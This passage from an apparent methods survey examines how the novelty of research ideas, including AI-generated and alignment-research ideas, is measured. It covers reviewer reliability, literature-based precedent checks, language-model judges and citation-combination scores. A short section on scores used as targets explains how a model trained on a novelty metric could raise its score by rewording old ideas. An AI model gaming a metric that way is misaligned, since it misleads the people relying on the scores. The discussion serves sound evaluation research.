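The study compared the model's highest-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary human ones, so the gap doesn't show that the model's ideas were more novel than those of researchers in general. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI ideas came from extensive sampling and retrieval, while each person contributed one idea. Most of the writers (37 of 49) thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The study also included only five human ideas about safety.

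The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% and 71.9% for reviews at two machine-learning conferences, where the reviewers could see experimental results.

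For novelty alone, Liu and colleagues found that two reviewers of the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and scores within one point 49.1% of the time. Most of this agreement would be expected by chance. If the reviewers had scored independently, with scores following a bell curve of the same spread, they would have matched about 15% of the time and come within one point about 44% of the time.

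### The number of raters

Averaging several ratings helps because the raters' individual errors partly cancel. Let r be the reliability of one rater, which is the correlation between the scores that two interchangeable raters give to the same ideas. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If one rater's reliability is 0.2, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.43, the average of ten has 0.71, and the average of sixteen has 0.8. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe an older method from creativity research, the Consensual Assessment Technique, that also averages ratings.

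*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) applies the formula to Si and colleagues' novelty ratings. Scores from random halves of the reviewers correlated at 0.262, which implies a reliability of about 0.42 for each idea's average score. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.11 to 0.61, because 67 of the 98 ideas had only two reviews. The averages are therefore a poor guide to which individual ideas are novel.

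Liu and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single reviewer's rating at about 0.25. Raising the reliability of the average rating to 0.8 would therefore take twelve reviewers per idea, or 1,176 reviews for 98 ideas. Si and colleagues' reviewers took 32 minutes per review on average, so the total would exceed 600 hours.

Comparing groups of ideas takes fewer raters per idea, since rating errors also cancel across ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* scored novelty in two ways, both with language models as judges. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.35 across individual ideas, but at 0.79 across the average scores of 14 combinations of model and idea-generation method. Some of this agreement could come from biases shared by the language-model judges.

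Averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, so high reliability can't show that they are judging novelty. Suppose that half of the variance raters share comes from the ideas' novelty, and the other half from a liking for polished proposals that is unrelated to novelty. If ten raters each have a reliability of 0.2, their average score has a reliability of 0.71, but its correlation with novelty is only √(0.71/2), or 0.60. Adding more raters could not raise the correlation above √0.5, or 0.71.

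### Scores after the research

A reviewer of a proposal has to imagine how the research will turn out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well reviewers' scores hold up once the research has been done. Forty-three researchers named their preferred topics, and each was randomly assigned an idea from the earlier study. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper, and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Each project then received four or five reviews from a pool of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from.

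| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, after execution | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by 1.05 points and the human ideas' by 0.01, a statistically significant difference. After execution, the human ideas scored slightly higher on every measure, but with only 43 ideas those differences could be chance. The drop isn't simply unusually high scores returning to normal, since the assignment was random and the executed AI ideas had started only slightly above the average for all AI ideas.

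It is odd that the novelty scores fell, because the methods had not changed. One reason may be that the new reviewers learned more from a finished paper. They commented far more often on missing comparisons and weak experiments, and a full description may also make it easier to recognize an older method. The scale itself may be another reason, because it defines an 8 as an idea with fresh insights that "significantly advance the topic" and a 10 as one that is both innovative and impactful. A reviewer who follows these definitions has to lower the novelty score when a method fails, although failure doesn't make an idea less new. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by nearly two points, so disappointing results could account for much of the drop in novelty. A novelty scale should define its scores only by how an idea differs from earlier work.

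The scores of individual ideas changed even more than the averages suggest. Novelty scores in the two studies had correlations of −0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ideas. Unreliable ratings would weaken the correlation, but they probably aren't the whole explanation. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.25 at both stages, and reviewers at both stages judge the same property, the expected correlation is about 0.5. With 43 ideas, the observed values are compatible with a true correlation of only up to about 0.3, although the estimate of reliability is uncertain. A proposal's novelty rating seems to predict poorly how novel reviewers will find the finished research.

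### Bias for and against novelty

Reviewers may recognize that an idea is novel and mark it down for that reason. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this by running a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigning evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Their earlier working paper on the competition, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this drop.

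Evaluators were also harsher on proposals closer to their own field. In *Evaluating New Ideas*, Foss (2014) contrasts this with the academic folklore that economists, for example, routinely reject anything that isn't economics. The finding about field is stronger than the one about novelty because random assignment allows a comparison between evaluators of the same proposal. The novelty finding compares different proposals, which may also differ in quality, although the researchers tried to adjust for that.

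Journals seem to treat novelty differently. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) studied submissions to 49 journals and found that editors were more likely to accept manuscripts with unusual combinations of references. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because journal reviewers can see whether a novel idea worked, while grant evaluators have to predict whether it will. Authors may also hold back novel work until it is convincing.

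That explanation doesn't fit Si and colleagues' first study, in which reviewers saw only proposals but seemed to reward novelty. Their overall scores correlated at 0.73 with their novelty scores and at only 0.10 with their feasibility scores. However, these reviewers had no money to allocate. The same reviewers also gave both the overall and novelty scores, so liking an idea could have raised both.

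This kind of bias matters when experts select ideas as well as rate them. If AI assistance produces a varied set of proposals and a panel then funds the safest, the panel's choices will make the funded set narrower than the original one. Analysts should therefore collect novelty ratings separately from funding recommendations.

### Ratings from 6,749 scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected far more ratings, with 25,139 usable sets from 6,749 scientists. They took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and asked 26 language models for hypotheses without showing them the authors' own. The preprints' authors then rated five hypotheses derived from their own paper, from 1 to 9, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true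 and willingness to adopt them.

Authors know the literature around their paper unusually well. Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, also relied on this knowledge by having authors rate 460 ideas based on their own computer-science papers. But authors also have a stake in their own hypotheses. In Bao and colleagues' data, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity between an AI hypothesis and the scientist's own was associated with a novelty rating 0.32 points lower and a probability rating 0.34 points higher. The same increase was associated with a 0.13-point rise in willingness to adopt the AI hypothesis, even among hypotheses rated equally for novelty, feasibility and probability.

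Scientists also valued probability more than novelty. An extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt a hypothesis by 0.31, compared with 0.12 for an extra point for novelty. Hypotheses unlike the scientist's own tended to lose more from seeming improbable than they gained from novelty. If researchers choose among AI suggestions in this way, they will tend to stay close to their existing work, however varied the suggestions are.

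This preference for the familiar may be consistent with Boudreau and colleagues' finding that evaluators are harsher on work close to their own, because the two studies measured different kinds of closeness. A specialist may easily find faults in a competitor's proposal from the same field and still welcome a hypothesis that matches their own view. Senior scientists in Bao and colleagues' study were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses but did not rate their quality significantly lower, which is another reason to ask about novelty and adoption separately.

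### Automatic metrics against the scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues also tested whether automatic metrics could reproduce the novelty ratings. They used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which one scientist had rated one hypothesis as more novel than the other, and checked whether each metric also scored that hypothesis higher. Embedding distance, the share of new word sequences, several measures of how surprising the text was, and a specialized idea evaluator all performed near chance.

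If each scientist's ratings were as unreliable as those in the NLP study, even a perfect measure of consensus novelty would pick the right hypothesis only about two-thirds of the time. The metrics scored well below that, but most of them compared a hypothesis with the background of one paper. The result therefore doesn't rule out the modest correlations with expert scores that Liu and colleagues found when they measured distance from a large collection of earlier papers.

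Language models did little better as judges. When they scored hypotheses on the scientists' scale, their scores correlated at no more than 0.35 with the human ratings on any of the qualities. They gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high scores. When asked which of two hypotheses was more novel, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research picked the same one as the scientist 61% of the time. But the models' answers to such questions were unstable when Bao and colleagues reworded the questions without changing their meaning.

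Language models can give human-like reasons for their verdicts about novelty and still differ substantially from experts. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes this result on RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas that experts had judged. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that paper reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviews do.

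Bao and colleagues got better results by training a 14-billion-parameter model on the scientists' preferences. It picked the hypothesis that scientists considered more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social-science pairs. They compare this with 61% agreement between human reviewers, but that figure comes from a different task, conference reviews of finished papers. The model learned to predict the scientists' judgments, including any biases they share, so its scores can't serve as an independent check on those judgments.

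### Questions about a set of ideas

A rating of one idea can't show how many other people have proposed it. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals contain the same idea and each reviewer reads four at random, about the average in Si and colleagues' study. Only 5% of reviewers would see the idea more than once, so the other 95% couldn't notice the repetition.

In both large studies, the researchers also removed repetition before the ratings. Si and colleagues discarded near-duplicates, and Bao and colleagues sent each scientist the five hypotheses that differed most in meaning. Bao and colleagues found that models without a reasoning step tended to give similar hypotheses, but they measured this with embeddings, not the scientists' ratings. Ratings of obviousness probably come closest to predicting repetition, because many people are likely to think of an obvious idea.

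Asking experts about several ideas together would be better. An analyst could mix summaries of 20 AI-assisted and 20 unassisted proposals and ask each expert to group those that pursue essentially the same idea. One sorting covers all 190 pairs within each set. Some experts will merge ideas more readily than others, but they will do so in both sets, so the comparison between the sets remains fair. Sorting once by research question and once by method would show whether the questions or the methods vary less.

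Experts could also judge pairs of ideas directly, for example by saying whether one project would still be worth doing if another team had just finished the other. This method needs no categories, but it takes many judgments because most random pairs will be different. Distinguishing a match rate of 2% from one of 5% would take roughly 600 pairs in each set. Choosing pairs with similar embeddings would reduce the work, but would miss repeated ideas that are worded differently.

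Neither sorting nor pairwise judgment detects an approach that nobody has proposed. Bao and colleagues found that scientists occasionally hypothesize that there is no effect or no relationship, and that all the models did so less often. Ratings of individual hypotheses could not have shown this gap, because raters see only the hypotheses that were proposed. To find such gaps, an analyst could have experts list the approaches they expect before they see any proposals, and then check each list against both sets of proposals. Every set will lack something, so the useful result is the difference in what the two sets lack.

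### Raters in alignment research

It would be hard to find enough raters in alignment research for precise scores. The 1,176 reviews needed for a reliability of 0.8 would require about 310 people if each wrote as many as Si and colleagues' reviewers did. With 50 people, each would have to write about 24 reviews, which would take more than 12 hours. In a small field, reviewers may also recognize a colleague's project even when the names have been carefully removed. It is more realistic to accept noisy scores for individual ideas and compare the averages of large groups of ideas, or to use the experts' time for sorting.

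More ratings from the same people wouldn't solve the problem of shared framings. If most alignment researchers think of deception as something to reduce by training on better examples, they may sort ten variants of that approach into ten groups because they know the differences well. They may also fail to notice that nobody has proposed changing how people deploy the models. If the researchers use the same AI assistants, the assistants may have encouraged both the narrow range of proposals and the framing that hides it. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that raters would also find such proposals more plausible because the proposals resemble the raters' own ideas.

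Raters from neighbouring fields, such as computer security or psychology, could help reveal a shared framing. But they may miss precedents within alignment research, and Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that they would score proposals more generously than insiders. Each group should therefore rate the same mix of AI-assisted and unassisted ideas, and the analyst should report the two groups' ratings separately. If insiders see ten approaches where outsiders see two, someone has to examine the proposals and decide which distinctions matter.

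## Searching the literature for an idea's precedents

In a precedent search, a person or language model looks for the earlier work closest to a proposal and compares the two point by point. This is a more specific task than rating the proposal on sight, when a reviewer compares it with whatever papers they remember. If the search succeeds, anyone can read the paper it found and check the verdict. If it finds nothing, either the idea is new or the search has failed, and the result looks the same in both cases.

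### Experts who presumed copying

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and told them to presume that each one copied earlier work and to find the original. Of the documents, 36 were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the code from Si and colleagues' blind comparison of AI and human ideas. Another four were examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten were papers by AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to manuscript.

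The experts scored similarity from 1 to 5. A 5 means the method corresponds one-to-one with methods in one or two earlier papers, and a 4 means a significant part of it comes from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi counted both as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm each case. The authors confirmed 12 of the 50 proposals (24%). Including six more cases in which the authors were unreachable raises the share to 36%. Seven of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 36 new proposals (19% of those), and the other five were among the 14 published examples.

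One of Si and colleagues' examples follows a 2023 paper's method step by step for measuring a language model's uncertainty, but calls the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Their blind reviewers did not notice the source.

Experts who presume copying may overestimate it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by at least two points. Source authors may also be quick to see their own work in a proposal. But the experts had limited time and could easily have missed other precedents. A larger problem for measuring narrowing is that the study included no human-written proposals, so it doesn't show that language models repeat earlier work more often than people do.

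### Automatic detectors

Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, and tested whether software could detect the copying.

| Method | Share of copies detected |
|---|---|
| Language model given the source paper | 89% (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Language model searching Semantic Scholar, a database of papers | 69% (GPT-4o), 51% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Language model relying on memory | 33% (GPT-4o), 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
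| OpenScholar, a literature search system | 0 of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector | 0 of 36 |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the search. GPT-4o's search found the source for about 77% of the copies and Claude's for about 58%, assuming the models compare texts equally well when they have the source. Newer models probably compare texts better, but that doesn't help when the search misses the source.

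Every proposal in this test was a copy, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, also measured false alarms. They disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. They also collected 400 model-written ideas that had no precedent in the comparison papers but were partly realized in later ones. Of the existing checks they tested, those that caught more copies also tended to reject more of these ideas. Their own check, ClaimNov, caught 97% of the copies and rejected 1.5% of the later-realized ideas.

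But ClaimNov searched at most 20 papers for each copy, always including the source. That is much closer to giving a model the source than to searching millions of papers. The false-alarm rate also covers only ideas that other researchers soon took up in part, so it doesn't measure how often the check would reject a new idea that nobody else was pursuing, which is the kind a narrowing field would lose first.

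### From proposal to verdict

The Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, and ClaimNov together illustrate the usual steps of an automated check:

1. **Extract the claims.** In ClaimNov, a language model reduces the proposal to between one and four claims, each about a problem, method, resource or result.
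2. **Retrieve papers.** The Idea Novelty Checker searches Semantic Scholar using keywords and possible titles that a model suggests, and again using the full text of the idea.
3. **Rank them.** It keeps the 100 papers with the embeddings closest to the idea's. A language model then ranks these by how well their purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application match the idea's, and the top ten go forward.
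4. **Compare.** GPT-4o compares the idea with the ten titles and abstracts, guided by 15 examples that experts have labelled.
5. **Give a verdict.** The output is "novel" or "not novel", with reasons that cite the papers. Other checks give a score.

The Idea Novelty Checker's standard for novelty is low. An idea passes if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combines these in a new way or applies them in a new area. For example, ten proposals that apply one known training method to ten different alignment failures could all pass.

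On 32 test ideas, the checker matched the experts' labels 26 times, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Given the same papers, the prompt from Si and colleagues' novelty check matched 25 times, for a kappa of 0.52. Shahid and colleagues describe this as about 13% higher agreement, but the two differ by only one matched idea. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who had also labelled the examples in the prompt.

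The ranking step seems to have a large effect. Of 58 ideas known not to be novel, the full system recognized 52. It recognized eight when the language model ranked papers by general relevance instead of by how well they matched each component of the idea, and three with keyword search alone. The drop from 52 to eight is hard to explain, because the two versions had about eight of their ten papers in common, so the decisive precedent would have to be among the other two almost every time. The test also included no novel ideas, so it can't show how often the system wrongly labels a novel idea as not novel.

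### LigBench's formula

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, give each idea a novelty score from 0 to 5. A language model first rates the idea. The system then retrieves related papers from Semantic Scholar and combines their cosine similarities to the idea:

s = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

An S-shaped curve converts s into a score, which falls as similarity rises:

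N_sim = 5 × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12(s − 0.72)))]

The final score gives this result a weight of 0.7 and the model's rating a weight of 0.3:

N = 0.7 × N_sim + 0.3 × N_model

Suppose a search returns ten papers with an average similarity of 0.65, the closest at 0.80, and a better search replaces a paper of average similarity with a close precedent at 0.95.

| | Precedent missed | Precedent found |
|---|---|---|
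| Highest similarity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Average similarity | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Combined similarity, s | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| N_sim | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Language model's rating | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Final novelty score | 2.7 | 1.9 |

If the search misses one paper, the score rises by almost a point. Even if the search finds it, the score doesn't come close to zero, because the model's rating adds 1.2 points whatever the search returns.

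Wang and colleagues chose the weights that made the score correlate best with human novelty judgments. The correlation was 0.724 for the mixture, 0.698 for similarity alone and 0.651 for the model's rating alone. They don't report how many ideas or raters these figures are based on, so the mixture's small advantage could be chance. LigBench retrieves precedents, but its novelty score is mostly an embedding distance and has the same weaknesses as other embedding distances. The score doesn't compare the precedents' methods with the idea's point by point.

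### Why searches miss precedents

A standard search tool usually finds an idea's precedent when the idea has only been reworded, but often misses it when something has been added. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection*, had a model write variants of ideas from language-processing papers, then used each variant to search for the original idea in a collection of more than 30,000 papers. The original appeared in the first five results for 98% of the rephrased ideas and 93% of those that kept only part of it, but for only 34% of those that extended it or combined it with another idea. Checking the first 20 results raised this last figure to 40%, and training the search tool on such variants raised the top-five figure to 41%. The test counted all the combinations as not novel, though some may have been new. Even so, the misses matter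 because research proposals often make a small addition to a known idea.

New names for existing techniques cause a similar problem, as with the "resonance graph" and the earlier case of "probabilistic opinion pooling". It should help to ask a model what terms older and neighbouring fields use for each part of the idea, and to search for all of them. This works only if the model recognizes the technique under its new name.

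Some precedents aren't in the database. Alignment researchers often publish ideas in forum posts or on company blogs, and many failed experiments are never published. A search of Semantic Scholar could make a proposal look new even if researchers had already discussed it widely on a forum. An analyst can add forum archives to the search, but has to ask researchers about unpublished work. Even for indexed papers, a check limited to titles and abstracts will miss an idea that appears only in an appendix.

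These misses matter most when they are more common in one group than another. Let c be the share of repeated ideas that a check catches, f the share of new ideas that it wrongly rejects, and q the share of all ideas that it rejects. The true share of repeated ideas is then

repeated = (q − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a check rejects 20% of both AI-assisted and unassisted proposals, with a false-alarm rate of 2% in each group. Suppose also that it catches 90% of repeated ideas among the unassisted proposals but only 50% among the AI-assisted ones, because language models rename more techniques. Then about 20% of the unassisted proposals and 38% of the AI-assisted ones repeat earlier ideas, a large difference hidden by the equal rejection rates. An analyst can estimate the catch rate, c, for each group by planting disguised copies of known papers, written in that group's style.

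### Models as judges of novelty

A language model can misjudge novelty even when it has the relevant papers. On RINoBench, a benchmark introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026), models gave human-like reasons but inaccurate verdicts. Schopf and Färber took the ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by at most one point, then converted the average into a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models didn't need to search, because they received a summary of each idea, written by a language model, and the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related papers.

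Seven models scored 277 test ideas. The best, GPT-5, had an average F1 of 17.2 out of 100 across the five scores. Choosing scores at random would give about 18.5. The models' average error ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points, while giving every idea a 3 would have produced an error of 0.86. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas that deserved it, and most of the models' scores were 3s and 4s.

The labels may account for part of this failure. The reviewers had read full papers and scored "novelty and significance" together, so an accurate judge of novelty alone would disagree with some of the scores. Models newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, may also do better. RINoBench covers only one conference, and *NovBench* (2026), another benchmark of models' novelty assessments, leaves additional venues to future work. Neither benchmark shows how well models judge alignment ideas.

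Showing a judge the ideas side by side can also affect its verdict. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by models with questions reconstructed from published papers. Language-model judges preferred the models' questions, especially when they saw the questions side by side. Human experts preferred the papers' questions. The comparison favoured the models because it set the best of five generated questions against one from the paper. If scores were random and there were no ties, the best of five would win 83% of the time.

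The experts also found many of the generated questions too narrow or too closely tied to one source paper. The judges often missed this unless Sinhahajari and colleagues explicitly asked them about it. An analyst looking for narrowing should therefore ask judges about scope separately from novelty.

### Scores used as targets

Wang and colleagues suggest using LigBench as a reward for training models to generate ideas. A model trained this way could raise its score by finding new ideas or by describing old ones in unusual words. If unusual wording lowers the combined similarity from 0.72 to 0.67, the final score rises by 0.5 points. For comparison, GPT-5.2's ideas scored only 0.7 points higher than GPT-4o's in LigBench's own evaluation.

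The same thing can happen without training when a system revises its proposals until they pass the check, as the agents could under the surprise filter in Anthropic's August 2026 experiment. This process favors wording that passes, even if no one intended to disguise anything. Scores from a check that helped select the ideas are therefore poor evidence of their novelty. A second check that the system has never used provides better evidence, particularly if people read the closest precedents it finds.

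### Hidden and artificial trends

A judge that avoids low scores understates a real decline in novelty. Suppose 10% of a field's ideas deserve a 1 and the rest deserve a 4, and a few years later 30% deserve a 1 and the rest still deserve a 4. The true average falls from 3.7 to 3.1. If the judge gives a 3 to every idea that deserves a 1, its average falls from 3.9 to 3.7, a third of the true decline.

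Replacing the judge during those years could easily hide the rest of the decline. A new model that scores every idea 0.2 points higher would keep the average at 3.9, and would create a rise if the ideas hadn't changed. Changing the embedding model can distort scores even more with a formula like LigBench's, whose midpoint of 0.72 comes from the typical similarities in its own data. SPECTER2's average similarity for unrelated research questions is 0.836, which LigBench's curve would convert into a score of 1.0 out of 5, as if the questions had close precedents.

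As with embedding scores, the remedy is to use the same judge, prompt and copy of the database for every year. The search for each idea must also exclude papers that appeared after it, or older ideas will seem to have been done before. However, the judge's training data may include later papers, and an analyst can't remove their effect on its judgments. Liu, Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by testing mostly on papers that appeared after the judge's training data ended. A study of past trends can't do that, because a judge trained before the later papers appeared may be too weak to make the comparison.

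## Unusual combinations of references

Researchers can score a paper's novelty from its reference list, without a judge or an embedding model. This assumes that new ideas are mostly new combinations of old ones, so a paper that cites sources rarely cited together has probably combined knowledge that other researchers rarely combine.

References are an imperfect record of where an idea came from. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with researchers who wrote landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. These researchers said their ideas came from practical problems and from talking to colleagues, and that they used references mainly to place an idea within the field. Scientists may also choose to make their work look conventional. Newton, for example, worked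 out his laws of gravitation with the new calculus but presented them in accepted geometry.

### Comparing journal pairs with chance

Uzzi and colleagues (2013) introduced the best-known score in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, which is also the source of the Newton example. They analysed 17.9 million papers in the Web of Science, a commercial database. For each paper, they listed every pair of references and replaced each reference with the journal that published it. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all papers from the same year.

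To find out how often a pair would occur by chance, a computer swaps citations between papers. If paper A cites X and paper B cites Y, then after the swap A cites Y and B cites X. Every paper keeps its number of references and its number of incoming citations, and the spread of both over time stays the same. Many rounds of swapping produce a set of randomized citation networks, which supply an expected count for each pair and a standard deviation:

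z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

If papers cite two journals together 4 times, and the number expected by chance is 10 with a standard deviation of 3, then z is −2. In 1980, the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* had a z of 21.55, so papers cited them together far more often than expected by chance. *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* had a z of −17.67, so papers cited them together far less often than expected.

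Each paper has one z for every pair in its reference list. The median describes the paper's typical combinations, and the 10th percentile describes its more unusual ones. A paper counts as novel if its 10th percentile is below zero, so at least about a tenth of its pairs are rarer than expected by chance. About 41% of papers from the 1980s and 1990s met this standard, but fewer than 4% had a median below zero.

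The size of z also depends on the number of papers. With four times as many papers, the same pair might occur 16 times where chance predicts 40. The standard deviation of a count usually grows with its square root, so it would be about 6 and z would be −4 instead of −2, although the combination is just as unusual. Half of all papers had a median z above 69.0 in the 1980s and above 99.5 in the 1990s, and the growth of the database could explain part of that rise. The sign of z doesn't change when all the counts grow by the same factor, so the share of papers with a median z below zero is a better measure of the trend. That share hardly changed, from 40.8% in the 1980s to 40.7% in the 1990s.

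Lee, Walsh and Wang proposed a simpler version in 2015 that avoids this problem by using a ratio:

commonness = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

Here N_ij is the number of reference pairs that join journals i and j in a given year, N_i and N_j are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. The paper's novelty is the negative natural logarithm of its 10th-percentile commonness. A pair that occurs 4 times when 10 occurrences are expected has a commonness of 0.4, which would give a novelty of 0.92 regardless of database size. A higher score means more novelty on this scale but less on the z scale.

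### Which papers become highly cited

Uzzi and colleagues then looked at "hits", the 5% of papers with the most citations eight years after publication. The table shows the share of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits.

| | 10th-percentile z below zero | 10th-percentile z above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median z in the upper half | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Median z in the lower half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

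The most successful papers added a few unusual combinations to a very conventional base. Papers with unusual combinations but a less conventional base did little better than the 5% average. The pattern held in other decades and across 243 fields. But this finding is about citations, so it doesn't show that the score measures novelty. Eight years may also be too short for novel papers, which tend to collect their citations late.

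Larger teams also produced novel papers more often. About 50% of papers with three or more authors had a 10th percentile below zero, compared with 36% of single-author papers. If teams in a field grow while its researchers adopt AI, the growth in team size alone could raise the share of novel papers and hide a narrowing of the field's ideas.

### First-time pairs

A pair can be rare and still be decades old. In 2017, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan proposed a score that counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gives more weight to pairs that seem harder to connect. Bornmann and colleagues give the formula as

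W = Σ (1 − cos J_ij), summed over the new pairs

The term cos J_ij is the cosine of the angle between two lists, one for each journal, of how often that journal was cited alongside every other journal in the previous three years. If two journals are usually cited alongside the same others, their cosine is near 1 and the pair adds almost nothing to the score. A paper with two new pairs, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.2, has a W of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The calculation leaves out the less-cited half of all journals, and a new pair counts only if another paper cites the two journals together within the next three years.

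That last condition filters out accidental pairs, but it makes a paper's novelty score depend on what other people do later. If a field narrows, fewer researchers will reuse the new combinations from the preceding years, so the papers that introduced them will score lower. The score is also unavailable for the most recent three years, when most of the AI assistance in alignment research has happened.

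Because W is a sum over pairs of references, papers with longer reference lists tend to score higher. Twenty references form 190 pairs, and forty form 780. An AI tool that helps authors find more papers to cite could therefore raise W without changing their ideas.

### Combinations of words and index terms

Other scores measure unusual combinations in a paper's text rather than in its references. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* describes several. One is the share of a paper's keyword pairs that have never occurred together in its field. Another pairs the terms for a paper's research question with the terms for its method. This score would suit alignment research because it could detect a familiar method applied to a new question.

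The study's own measure uses MeSH terms, the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical papers. It calculates three distances between each pair of terms, based on how often they occur together, how similar their embeddings are, and how far apart they are in the library's hierarchy of subjects. It then combines the three distances, using weights of 0.750, 0.073 and 0.177 respectively. The most distant 10% of all pairs count as novel, and a paper's score is the share of its pairs that are novel.

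One of its examples shows how such a score can mislead. A paper on measuring heterogeneity scored high partly because "Humans" and "Image Processing, Computer-Assisted" are far apart in the hierarchy and rarely occur together in the study's data. But using computers to process images of people is routine in medicine. The distances also come from papers published up to 2019, while the scored papers date from 2007 to 2015. If a paper from 2008 introduced a combination that later became standard, the combination would be scored as ordinary.

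A new name such as "resonance graph" also raises a paper's text-based score, because it forms a new pair with every other keyword in the paper. Bornmann and colleagues tested a simple text score, the share of a paper's keywords that were new to its subject category. Papers with higher scores were less likely to receive three of the four novelty tags that experts could give.

### Two tests against experts' tags

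Those tags come from F1000Prime, a service where experts recommend biomedical papers and label them, for example as a "new finding" or a "confirmation" of earlier work. Bornmann and colleagues took 23,206 recommended papers from 2013 to 2015 and tested whether those with higher novelty scores received more of the tags that imply novelty. They used Lee, Walsh and Wang's version of the atypicality score, not the original z. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers*, from 2026, used the original z and tags from the same service, now called H1 Connect.

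| Tag | Atypicality in Bornmann and colleagues (higher = more novel) | W in Bornmann and colleagues (higher = more novel) | z in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (lower = more novel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% | −1.60 |
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% | +0.81 |
| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% | −2.44 |
| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% | −1.10 |

The percentages are the change in the expected number of tags when the score rises by one standard deviation. The last column is the difference in z between tagged papers and similar papers without novelty tags.

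In the 2019 test, atypicality was associated with all four tags in the expected direction. It was also lower among papers that confirmed earlier results. But even with the year of publication included, the models explained at most about 3% of the variation in any tag, by a standard measure of fit. The score might help compare large groups of papers, but it is a poor guide to any single paper.

W had the wrong sign for three of the four tags, and Bornmann and colleagues advise against relying on it. I'm not sure this was a fair test. Co-citation counts can't be negative, so each cosine lies between 0 and 1, and W can't be negative either. But their summary of the data lists a minimum of −152.86, which suggests that at least some of the scores are wrong. They also sorted papers into three levels of novelty, a grouping that negative values should affect less, and the results were no better.

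The two studies' scales run in opposite directions, so the studies disagree on "new finding", where both numbers are positive, and agree on everything else. The 2026 study took its z-scores from SciSciNet, a public database, and correctly treats lower values as more novel. *Scientific tools and Innovation* (2026), which uses a later version of the database, also counts papers with a score below zero as novel.

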